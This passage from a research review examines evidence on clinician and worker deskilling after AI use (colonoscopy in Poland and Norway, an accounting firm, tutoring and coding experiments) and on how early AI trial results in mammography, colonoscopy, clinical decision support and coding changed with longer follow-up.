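If the doctor's own detection rate later falls from 70% to 50%, the measured rate for the doctor and AI together falls only from 94% to 90%. The better the AI, the smaller the drop in the measured rate. The doctor's full loss of skill matters when the system breaks down, when the hospital stops paying for it, or when a patient has a kind of polyp that the AI tends to miss.

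Deskilling is a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with AI. To measure it, researchers have to test people with the AI off.

### Lost skills, missing skills and reduced effort

Someone who does badly without the AI may have lost a skill they once had. Or they may never have learned it, because the AI was already doing that part of the job when they started. *When AI performs, what remains?*, the review mentioned earlier, reports that some researchers call this "never-skilling". They may also still have the skill but try less hard because they are used to having help.

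These explanations call for different comparisons. To find a lost skill, researchers can compare people with their own past performance. That doesn't work for trainees, who can improve every month and still end up behind where they would have been without AI. Researchers need to compare them with similar trainees who learned without it. If the problem is effort, performance should recover quickly once people accept that the help is gone, or if someone pays them for good results, whereas a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

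People can probably perform noticeably worse after losing access to AI just because they try less hard. *When AI performs, what remains?* describes experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading problems. Some had an AI assistant for about ten minutes and then lost it. They went on to solve fewer problems and give up more often than people who had never had it, especially if they had asked it for answers instead of hints. Adults don't forget arithmetic in ten minutes, so reduced motivation or the sudden change in conditions is a better explanation than lost skill.

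### Colonoscopy in Poland

Colonoscopy is a good place to look for deskilling because it has a standard measure of performance, the adenoma detection rate (ADR), which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one precancerous polyp. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced computer-aided detection (CADe), software that marks suspected polyps on the video. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

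The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 unaided procedures afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusted for patient differences, the odds ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89).

A real drop of this size could lead to deaths. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that each 1-point increase in ADR corresponds to a 3% reduction in the risk of a later cancer. If the relationship also holds in reverse, a 6-point drop would raise that risk by about 20%. However, the number of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after). Advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could have missed a fairly large change in either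 direction.

The study's main weakness is that all four centres introduced AI within three weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The patients who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases with fewer adenomas to find.

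Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' sex, whether they were over 60, and whether they had alarm symptoms such as bleeding. This barely changed the result. The share of men had risen, which should have increased detection. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for 37% of patients, and the adjustment could not correct for unrecorded differences between patients. Zhou (2025) considers such differences a major concern in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology.

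The drop also varied widely between centres and doctors. At one centre the rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at another it fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and for the 14 male doctors from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The five women did about a quarter of the later procedures but account for about two thirds of the shortfall in detections. Centres and doctors with unusually good results in one period tend to do less well in the next, even if nothing has changed. This could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the overall average fell.

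If AI did cause the drop, reduced effort seems a more likely reason than lost skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise a polyp within three months, during which they still worked without AI on many days. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, also suspected overreliance (Fortune, 2025). The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were searching less carefully.

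In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with reliable AI may practise spotting polyps less and put more effort into other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera reaches the whole bowel lining. This would be harmless as long as they kept enough unaided skill to cope when the AI fails or misleads them. The interpretation is plausible, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

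Deskilling could also make AI look better in a pilot. In the three months after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors' ADR was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, so a pilot that alternated AI days with ordinary days would have shown a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same doctors' rate before they had AI, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that deskilled control groups may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Zhou points out that this depends on whether the doctors in those control groups had been using AI, which varies from trial to trial.

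### Colonoscopy in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed to do at least 100 procedures in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

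Unaided detection did not change significantly in either group. The experienced doctors are the natural comparison with Poland.

| | Poland | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided procedures | 1,443 | 2,120 |
| What counts as a detection | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection after AI | 22.4% | 27.2% |
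| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| When the later unaided procedures took place | On days between AI use | After the AI was gone |

The Norwegian interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69, so these six doctors probably didn't have as large a loss as the Polish doctors. But the two intervals overlap, and an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a drop from about 28% to 24%, is compatible with both studies. A rough calculation from the intervals suggests that if the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time.

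The studies' results could also differ because the Norwegian measure, unlike ADR, ignores polyps smaller than 5 mm. If doctors who have used AI start to miss mainly the smallest polyps, ADR would fall while the Norwegian measure stayed the same. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, but neither study tested it.

Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If the Polish drop came from relying on AI, it might disappear soon after doctors stop using it, and an average over the 100 or more procedures that followed would hardly show it. That would be good news for a hospital that gives up the software permanently, but less reassuring for one where the software is sometimes unavailable, because its doctors would be in the same position as those in Poland.

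The design of the Norwegian study could also hide a loss of skill. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, so any change over time is mixed up with the effect of the AI. For the experienced doctors, the first and last phases were about ten months apart on average. If they improved for other reasons during those months, that could have offset some deskilling.

This is a bigger problem for the trainees, whose first and last phases were about 17 months apart. Their odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). If they would have improved over that time without AI, staying level could mean that AI held them back. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 procedures, so these trainees may not have improved much without AI either. The trainees with the three lowest detection rates at the start each did 25 or fewer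 procedures in the last phase, so the study has very little data on the people most at risk of never learning the skill.

With only six experienced doctors, each one's change strongly affects the overall result. Three improved and three got worse. One doctor's detection rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the 27.7% comes from just 47 procedures. AI did not significantly change the experienced doctors' detection rates while they were using it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Doctors who never came to rely on the AI would have had no reason to lose skill, so the result may not apply to doctors who do rely on it.

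A longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years, found no decline either. Pedersen and colleagues report that unaided detection held up after AI was introduced. Doctors with high detection rates kept improving, while those with low rates showed no significant change. The title of an editorial about the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, claims more than this evidence supports. Doctors can improve through ordinary practice over three years, and the study had no comparison group to show whether they would have improved more without AI.

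In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish study is a good reason to test for deskilling, but not to assume that unaided detections will fall by a fifth at every hospital that uses AI.

### An accounting firm that lost its expertise

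The clearest example of lost expertise comes from accounting, where the loss took years to appear. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) studied a firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. In 2008 the firm began using software that calculated how much value assets such as buildings and vehicles had lost, and prepared the tax reports. The software followed the complicated national rules so well that the tax office's once-frequent questions almost stopped.

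The accountants gradually stopped thinking about the work. They submitted the software's reports without examining them, and when the tax office asked a question, one accountant pasted in the software's suggested reply. The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely read the explanations. The firm had tried to prevent this by making one employee responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but another accountant recalled not paying attention in the training sessions because the rules were already built into the software.

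In 2015 managers decided to replace several systems with a single one, which had no special functions for these assets. The accountants had to do much of the work in Excel and found that they no longer knew how. The employee responsible for training left soon after the decision, and the others had to relearn the task through laborious practice. Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets* reports that the firm's clients had major problems as a result.

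Reduced effort can't easily explain this, because the accountants were legally responsible for the reports. One had done the work by hand for years before the software arrived, so she had lost a skill. Two others had joined around the time it arrived and had never learned the harder parts. A before-and-after test would have detected the first accountant's loss but could have missed the problem in the other two.

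A two-month pilot in 2008 would have correctly found that the software saved time and reduced errors, and both findings remained true for seven years. The loss of expertise became a problem only when the firm removed the software. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept that losing a skill doesn't matter if nobody needs it any more, and this firm might have managed well for many more years if it had kept the software.

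The study can't show when the skills disappeared, or how quickly. It relies on 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them about events years earlier, and nobody had tested the accountants before 2008. The researchers came across the problem by chance at one firm while studying automation more generally, so the study can't show how common it is. The software followed fixed rules and was very reliable. Generative AI makes more visible mistakes, which might keep users more alert, but it can also take over a much wider range of work.

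### Learning with an AI assistant

Experiments can show more clearly whether AI causes people to learn less, but nearly all of them are short. *When AI performs, what remains?* summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4-based tutor got practice grades 48% higher than the control group's, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without the tutor. A school that judged the tutor by practice grades would have concluded that it helped students learn, when in fact they learned less.

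A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss, so the problem was probably that students let the tutor do the work. The exam results show that they had learned less by the time they lost access, but not whether they caught up later or whether the gap would have kept growing over a school year.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar test with 52 software developers, carried out as part of an Anthropic research programme. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library (a collection of ready-made code), and half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the AI users hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. According to Anthropic, the largest gap was on questions about finding and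 explaining errors, the skill people need to check AI-written code.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where developers stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked good questions may just have been better learners.

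None of the developers knew the library beforehand, so this is evidence that people didn't acquire a skill, rather than that they lost one. It covers only the first half hour, and the instruction to work as fast as possible probably encouraged developers to hand over the work. Someone who used the library every day would run into errors and might learn from them, so the gap could close within weeks. If the AI fixed those errors too, the gap could widen.

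In another experiment, some of the benefit remained when people worked without AI again. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and reply to an email from their boss. AI raised less-educated participants' scores by 1.24 standard deviations and more-educated participants' scores by 0.83. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Less-educated participants who had used AI still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't, while more-educated participants scored about the same whether or not they had used it.

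The experiment took 21 minutes on average, and the final questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. The result shows that people remembered some of what the AI had helped them work out, but not that they could solve a new problem better or would keep any advantage until the following week. The participants who did substantially better on these questions were those who had both used the AI heavily and put sustained effort into the task themselves.

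These results may differ because the participants differed in how much they could have learned without the AI. Students and developers in the experiments with losses could have learned by struggling with the problems, and the AI removed some of that struggle. Many of the less-educated adults in Argentina might not have understood the business problem at all without help. If so, a good explanation from the AI would have given them something to remember.

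A three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers suggests that the effect also depends on experience. *When AI performs, what remains?* reports that AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average. A firm that looked only at the AI-assisted drafts would have concluded that its juniors were benefiting most. Three months is long enough for habits to form, but much too short to show how skilled the juniors will be when they become senior lawyers.

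To study effects over several years, researchers have to rely on observational data. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) tracked 10,419 users of the programming site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. The site doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so two people can submit equally good work even if only one of them could have written it alone. Yao linked these records to the entrants of two major programming competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns suggest that people who use AI alongside their own practice get through the qualifying rounds, while those who use it instead of practising do not. But the programmers decided for themselves how to use AI, and those who let it replace their practice may have been less committed from the start.

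## What did longer follow-up of clinical decision support find?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians advice or warnings about a particular patient. The drug alerts and polyp detectors described earlier are examples. Hospitals have used some kinds for decades, so we can compare early results with later ones.

A later result can come from following the same patients until a disease appears, from following the same clinicians as they gain experience, or from a new study at other hospitals. Only studies that follow clinicians show directly how a tool's effect changes the longer they use it, and such studies are rare. Early and late results may therefore disagree for reasons that have little to do with time.

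### The first mammography software

In 1998, the US regulator approved the first software for marking suspicious areas on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) reported promising results from an early test in which 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, 31 of whom had been cleared at screening and later developed cancer. The radiologists identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings with the software and 32.2% without it. With the software, they also recalled more healthy women for further tests, 23.9% compared with 16.9%.

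About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with well under 1% at an ordinary screening. If 2 in every 1,000 screened women had a cancer as hard to see as these, then at the test's rates the software would lead to 0.2 more cancers found and about 70 more recalls per 1,000 women, or roughly 350 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Radiologists recall fewer women in the clinic than in a test like this, so the real trade-off was probably better, but the rise in sensitivity alone doesn't show the extra recalls. The software also marked at least one area in 82% of the women without cancer. In ordinary screening nearly all its marks would be false alarms, which could cause the alert fatigue described earlier.

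Radiologists began using the software before there was evidence from ordinary screening. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it for 74% of mammograms in 2008. In 2007, Fenton and colleagues published a study using a registry that linked mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. It covered 1998 to 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate overall with the software. A second registry study in 2011 found that the software led to more recalls, but no more cancers detected and no sign of detection at an earlier stage.

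Some radiologists in the 2007 study were new to the software, so inexperience could have worsened their results. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for the results in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), which used mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The researchers told HealthDay that radiologists should have known the software well by then (*Computer aided mammograms may not be worth the cost*, 2015). They compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. According to a summary from France's Institut national du cancer, radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. They correctly cleared almost the same share of healthy women, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The ASCO Post reports that they found more cases of ductal carcinoma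 in situ, an early form of cancer that may never spread, with the software.

Mammograms weren't randomly assigned to be read with or without the software, so the two groups of women could have differed. But radiologists who worked both with and without it were less likely to detect a cancer when they used it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). The interval is too wide to show how much worse they did with the software, but it makes it unlikely that the study missed a benefit.

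The gap more likely came from the design of the early test than from a benefit that faded with exposure, because registry data from the first years of use already showed no benefit. The test used an unusual mix of cases and made missed cancers easier to notice than the harm from false alarms. Following the 19 radiologists for five years with the same test cases wouldn't have corrected these problems. In a commentary that MDedge published in adapted form, Fenton argued that society should withhold broad investment in new medical technology until it has been proven in large samples to work in practice.

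### Modern AI in Swedish breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer kind of AI and followed women long enough to count interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

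Sánchez describes three successive analyses of the trial.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | With AI | Standard reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening, first 80,033 women | 6.1 | 5.1 | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) |
| Found at screening, all women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, two-year follow-up | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, tested whether AI was non-inferior, defined in advance as raising that rate by no more than 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% rise, so AI met this standard. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) says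 that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%. That is the central estimate, based on 82 cases with AI and 93 without, and the true effect could be a much larger reduction or a modest increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the reduction as non-significant.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, but most of this rise came from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would have been 78.4% (338 of 431).

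Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Two years of follow-up is too short to explain the other 65. Some may be cancers that standard screening would have found a round or two later, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis. The expert panel considers a benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide a better test, because the control group's total number of cancers should gradually catch up if AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

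MASAI followed the women for longer than it followed the radiologists. Screening ran from April 2021 to December 2022, so no radiologist used the AI in the trial for more than about 20 months. If radiologists start to check less carefully in their third year, this will harm women screened after the trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told ecancer that these regions should monitor how its effects vary over time.

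The contrast with the older software is encouraging, but the tools were used differently. The older software added marks for a radiologist who usually read alone, whereas the AI in MASAI also selected mammograms for a second reader. Better software and this different use could both have contributed to the better result.

### AI in colonoscopy

Early trials of computer-aided detection in colonoscopy reported large gains in the adenoma detection rate (ADR). Sánchez cites one trial of 685 patients in which the ADR rose from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another of 1,058 patients in which it rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. Spadaccini and colleagues report that pooling 44 trials gave a smaller gain, from 36.7% to 44.7%.

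Some later trials appear to contradict these results. Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, studied 914 patients at five German practices. The adenoma detection rate was 34.5% with AI and 32.9% without it. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the rates at four high-performing Taiwanese hospitals were 58.5% and 53.3%, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

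Neither trial is good evidence that AI doesn't help. The 95% confidence interval was −4.5 to 7.7 points in Germany and −0.1 to 10.5 in Taiwan, so both trials are compatible with a useful gain. Lux and colleagues planned their trial to detect a gain of about 9 points, based on early results. They later calculated that confirming a difference as small as the one they observed would take more than 6,000 patients per group. An exaggerated early result can therefore lead researchers to run later trials that are too small, making it look as if the tool has stopped working.

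Studies of routine practice had also generally found no benefit until *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), a much larger study in the US Veterans Health Administration (VA). The researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients, a method called cluster randomisation. Of 139 facilities, 42 received AI devices between October 2022 and February 2023, and the rest served as controls. Doctors chose when to switch the devices on, and the researchers measured adenoma detection from routine records of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

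The ADR rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The difference between these changes is a gain of 4.9 points, about a third of the 14-point gain in the early trial of 685 patients and about 60% of the 8-point average across the 44 trials. The 4.9-point gain is almost the same as the estimate from Taiwan.

### Why the colonoscopy results shrank

The table below combines the patients from 48 randomised trials listed in *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026). Simply adding up patients ignores differences between the trials, so the figures are only a rough guide.

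| Trials | Number | ADR without AI | ADR with AI | Gain, to nearest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2019–2020 | 8 | 23.0% | 33.2% | 10 |
| Published 2021–2023 | 21 | 41.6% | 47.0% | 5 |
| Published 2024–2025 | 19 | 41.6% | 48.3% | 7 |
| ADR without AI under 25% | 10 | 19.6% | 27.7% | 8 |
| ADR without AI 25% to 50% | 30 | 38.6% | 46.1% | 7 |
| ADR without AI over 50% | 8 | 61.2% | 62.7% | 1 |

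The gain fell after the first eight trials but didn't keep falling. Seven of those eight took place in China, and in most of those seven, doctors in the control group found adenomas in far fewer patients than doctors in later trials elsewhere did. So the early drop is probably due more to where the trials took place than to doctors tiring of the AI.

The small gains in the lower half of the table may understate how much AI helps where detection is already high, because ADR counts a patient only once. If a doctor has already found one adenoma in a patient, finding a second with AI doesn't raise ADR. In Taiwan, the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy rose significantly, from 1.20 to 1.41, even though the increase in ADR was not quite significant.

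But grouping trials by their control group's result exaggerates this pattern. A control group that did well by luck puts its trial in the top category and also makes the AI's gain look small. The VA study avoided this problem by grouping doctors by their detection rates before the devices arrived and comparing their later change with that of similar doctors at control facilities. It found gains at every level. Dominitz had expected AI to help weaker doctors more, but told GI & Hepatology News in *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* that even doctors who started above 65% improved. Among doctors who started below the 40% benchmark, 55% of those with AI later reached it, but so did 20% of those without AI, so the software didn't cause all of the improvement.

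Publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often, could also have inflated the early average. Lux and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 43 trials that rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, partly for this reason. Shinozaki and colleagues found similar gains when they excluded trials with ties to manufacturers, which makes commercial influence a less likely explanation. However, they couldn't include unpublished trials.

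Being observed could have affected the results in either direction. Lux and colleagues mention a study in which doctors who knew their bowel inspections were being timed took longer and found more adenomas. In a trial, this would help both groups and could leave less for the AI to find. But doctors know when the AI is on, so they could also search harder with it. In Taiwan, doctors took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera in the AI group, but the times barely differed in Germany or in a VA subset of over 13,000 procedures. The VA gain is therefore unlikely to come mainly from longer inspections.

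The smaller VA gain could also reflect incomplete use. About three quarters of the 124 doctors surveyed said they used AI in more than 80% of their screening and follow-up colonoscopies, so the study measured the effect of having AI available, which is what a health system needs to know before buying it. The doctors' impressions were a poor guide to that effect, since 40% of them thought AI had made no difference to their detection rate, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026).

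### What the colonoscopy studies leave open

The VA result shows that a benefit can hold in routine practice, but a single figure covers the period after the devices arrived, so we can't tell whether the benefit grew or shrank with exposure. The VA has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will lose the control group needed to find out.

The extra detections also may not prevent cancer. In Taiwan, the gain came mainly from adenomas of 5 mm or less, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Under US guidelines, more patients in the AI group would need another colonoscopy after three to five years (10.4% versus 7.2%), mostly after the trial ended. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (Saridakis, Mavroudis and Souglakos, 2026) reports that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths. A large European trial is now studying both.

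One analysis of US health records found that the rate of interval colorectal cancer was nearly half as high with AI, according to *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026). But it compared patients from 2015–2019 with patients from 2022–2025 (*AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*, HMP Global Learning Network), so better cameras, changes in screening or different patients could have caused some of the difference. People examined in 2025 had also had little time to develop a cancer by 2026, which would favour AI unless the researchers allowed the same follow-up time in both periods.

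### Computerised ordering

Computerised ordering systems let doctors prescribe drugs and request tests on a screen instead of on paper. Like the drug alerts described earlier, most rely on fixed rules. Early results were very good. After a Boston hospital introduced such a system in the 1990s, its rate of serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%.

In 2005, by contrast, Han and colleagues reported a higher death rate at the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh after it switched to computerised ordering over six days in 2002. They studied 1,942 children who had been transferred there for specialised care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 children died (2.8%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.6%). After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high after the switch as before it (95% confidence interval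 1.9 to 5.6).

Han and colleagues described several ways the new system delayed treatment. Staff had previously prepared drugs while a child was on the way, but the system didn't accept orders until the child had arrived and been registered. Entering orders took longer, which kept doctors and nurses away from the bedside. The hospital had also moved its drugs from the wards to a central pharmacy at about the same time. A pilot that measured only prescribing errors would have missed these problems.

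But this was a before-and-after study at one hospital, and the five months after the switch fell mostly in winter, when serious childhood infections are more common. Those months also covered only the hardest part of learning a new system. The deaths could have resulted from a temporary disruption, a lasting fault in the system, or a bad winter, and the data can't fully separate these explanations.

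Results from other hospitals suggest that how a hospital introduced the system mattered a great deal. Seattle Children's Hospital used software from the same vendor and had prepared standard order sets for intensive care. Del Beccaro and colleagues reported in 2006 that the death rate in its intensive care unit fell from 4.2% in the 13 months before the switch to 3.5% in the 13 months after. A rough confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.3 percentage points to a rise of 0.7, so an increase as large as Pittsburgh's is very unlikely. Longhurst and colleagues found in 2010 that the adjusted death rate at a children's hospital at Stanford was 20% lower in the 18 months after the switch.

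The Stanford result doesn't prove that computerised ordering saves lives, because it also comes from a before-and-after comparison and other care may have improved. But the three hospitals' results show why a result from one site is a poor forecast for another. Hospitals that had seen only Pittsburgh's pilot might have rejected a system they could have introduced safely, while those that had seen only Seattle's might have overlooked the danger of delaying urgent orders.

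### Reporting times at two Beijing hospitals

A slow start can make a pilot understate a tool's benefit. *Measuring the Impact of AI on Report-Drafting Efficiency in Chest Computed Tomography Interpretation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies that followed the same clinicians into a second year. At two Beijing hospitals, AI marked possible lung nodules (small growths) on chest scans and drafted report text. The researchers compared the time 74 radiologists spent on chest scans with the time they spent on other scans, which they read without AI.

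| Minutes to draft a report | Before AI | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anzhen, chest scans | 9.22 | 8.46 | 6.63 |
| Anzhen, other scans | 7.36 | 7.30 | 7.39 |
| Changgung, chest scans | 6.09 | 7.18 | No data |
| Changgung, other scans | 7.70 | 7.90 | No data |

At Beijing Anzhen Hospital, AI was associated with reports taking 0.70 minutes less in the first year (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 1.35) and 2.66 minutes less in the second (1.96 to 3.35). A one-year pilot there would have measured only about a quarter of the second-year reduction. At Tsinghua Changgung Hospital, reports took 0.90 minutes longer with AI in the first year, but the confidence interval ran from 0.28 minutes less to 2.08 minutes longer.

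Liu and colleagues suggest that radiologists lose time while they adapt to AI and save time later. This is plausible, but neither hospital showed both effects. Anzhen's radiologists were already faster in their first year with AI, and the study ended before Changgung's second year. Changgung's radiologists may have since caught up or stayed slower, or the apparent slowdown may not have been real. Anzhen's radiologists were also more experienced and started with much longer reporting times, so they may have had more time to save.

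The study's combined result, an increase of 0.86 minutes across both hospitals, is misleading. Anzhen supplied 21% of the chest scans before AI and 75% afterwards, and its chest reports already took longer before AI. The average time per chest report would therefore have risen even if neither hospital's times had changed. Pooling sites that adopt a tool at different dates can make a change in the mix of sites look like an effect of the tool.

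A change in patients could explain part of Anzhen's large second-year saving. Chest scans there almost quadrupled, from 7,880 before AI to 30,314 afterwards, while other scans rose by about half. The second year also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic. If many of the extra chest scans were routine checks of healthy lungs, radiologists could have reported them faster even without AI. Liu and colleagues excluded the first months of the pandemic and found similar results after adjusting for where patients came from, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

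### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, also had a slow start with AI Consult, the assistant tested in the Kenyan trial described earlier. In 2025, Penda and OpenAI reported the first large study of the tool, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

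The tool's benefit depended on how Penda introduced it. At first, clinicians with the tool left about as many serious warnings unresolved as clinicians without it would have. Penda then coached them, asked colleagues to promote the tool and tracked how people used it, and the share of visits that ended with a serious warning fell by about half. A pilot that stopped before the coaching would have found little benefit. A clinic that installs the software without similar support may never see the same drop in warnings.

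Clinicians also triggered fewer serious warnings at the start of visits as the study went on. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out, a benefit that would last even if the tool were unavailable. They could also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger warnings, without treating patients differently.

The randomised trial, reported in 2026, found no significant difference in treatment failure. The trial measured patients' recovery, while the 2025 study mainly measured errors in their records, so the result doesn't mean that the earlier benefit had faded. Many people seen in primary care recover even after a mistake. If AI reduced treatment failures by 15%, the rate would fall only from 2% to 1.7%, and a trial would need more than 30,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The tool could be preventing real mistakes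 but improving recovery too little for a trial of ordinary size to detect.

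## What did longer follow-up of workplace AI find?

Workplace software often keeps a dated record of what people do, so researchers can track an AI tool's effect month by month. Depending on the study, the gains disappeared within two months, held steady for about five, or were still growing after nine.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI that can change many files at once and run the programs it writes. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It matched them with 1,380 projects that hadn't adopted Cursor but used the same programming languages and had similar histories of activity, then compared how the two groups changed each month.

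In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as much code as the comparison predicted. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain. Lines added rose by 29% on average across all the months after adoption. That average combines a large initial increase with several months of little or no effect.

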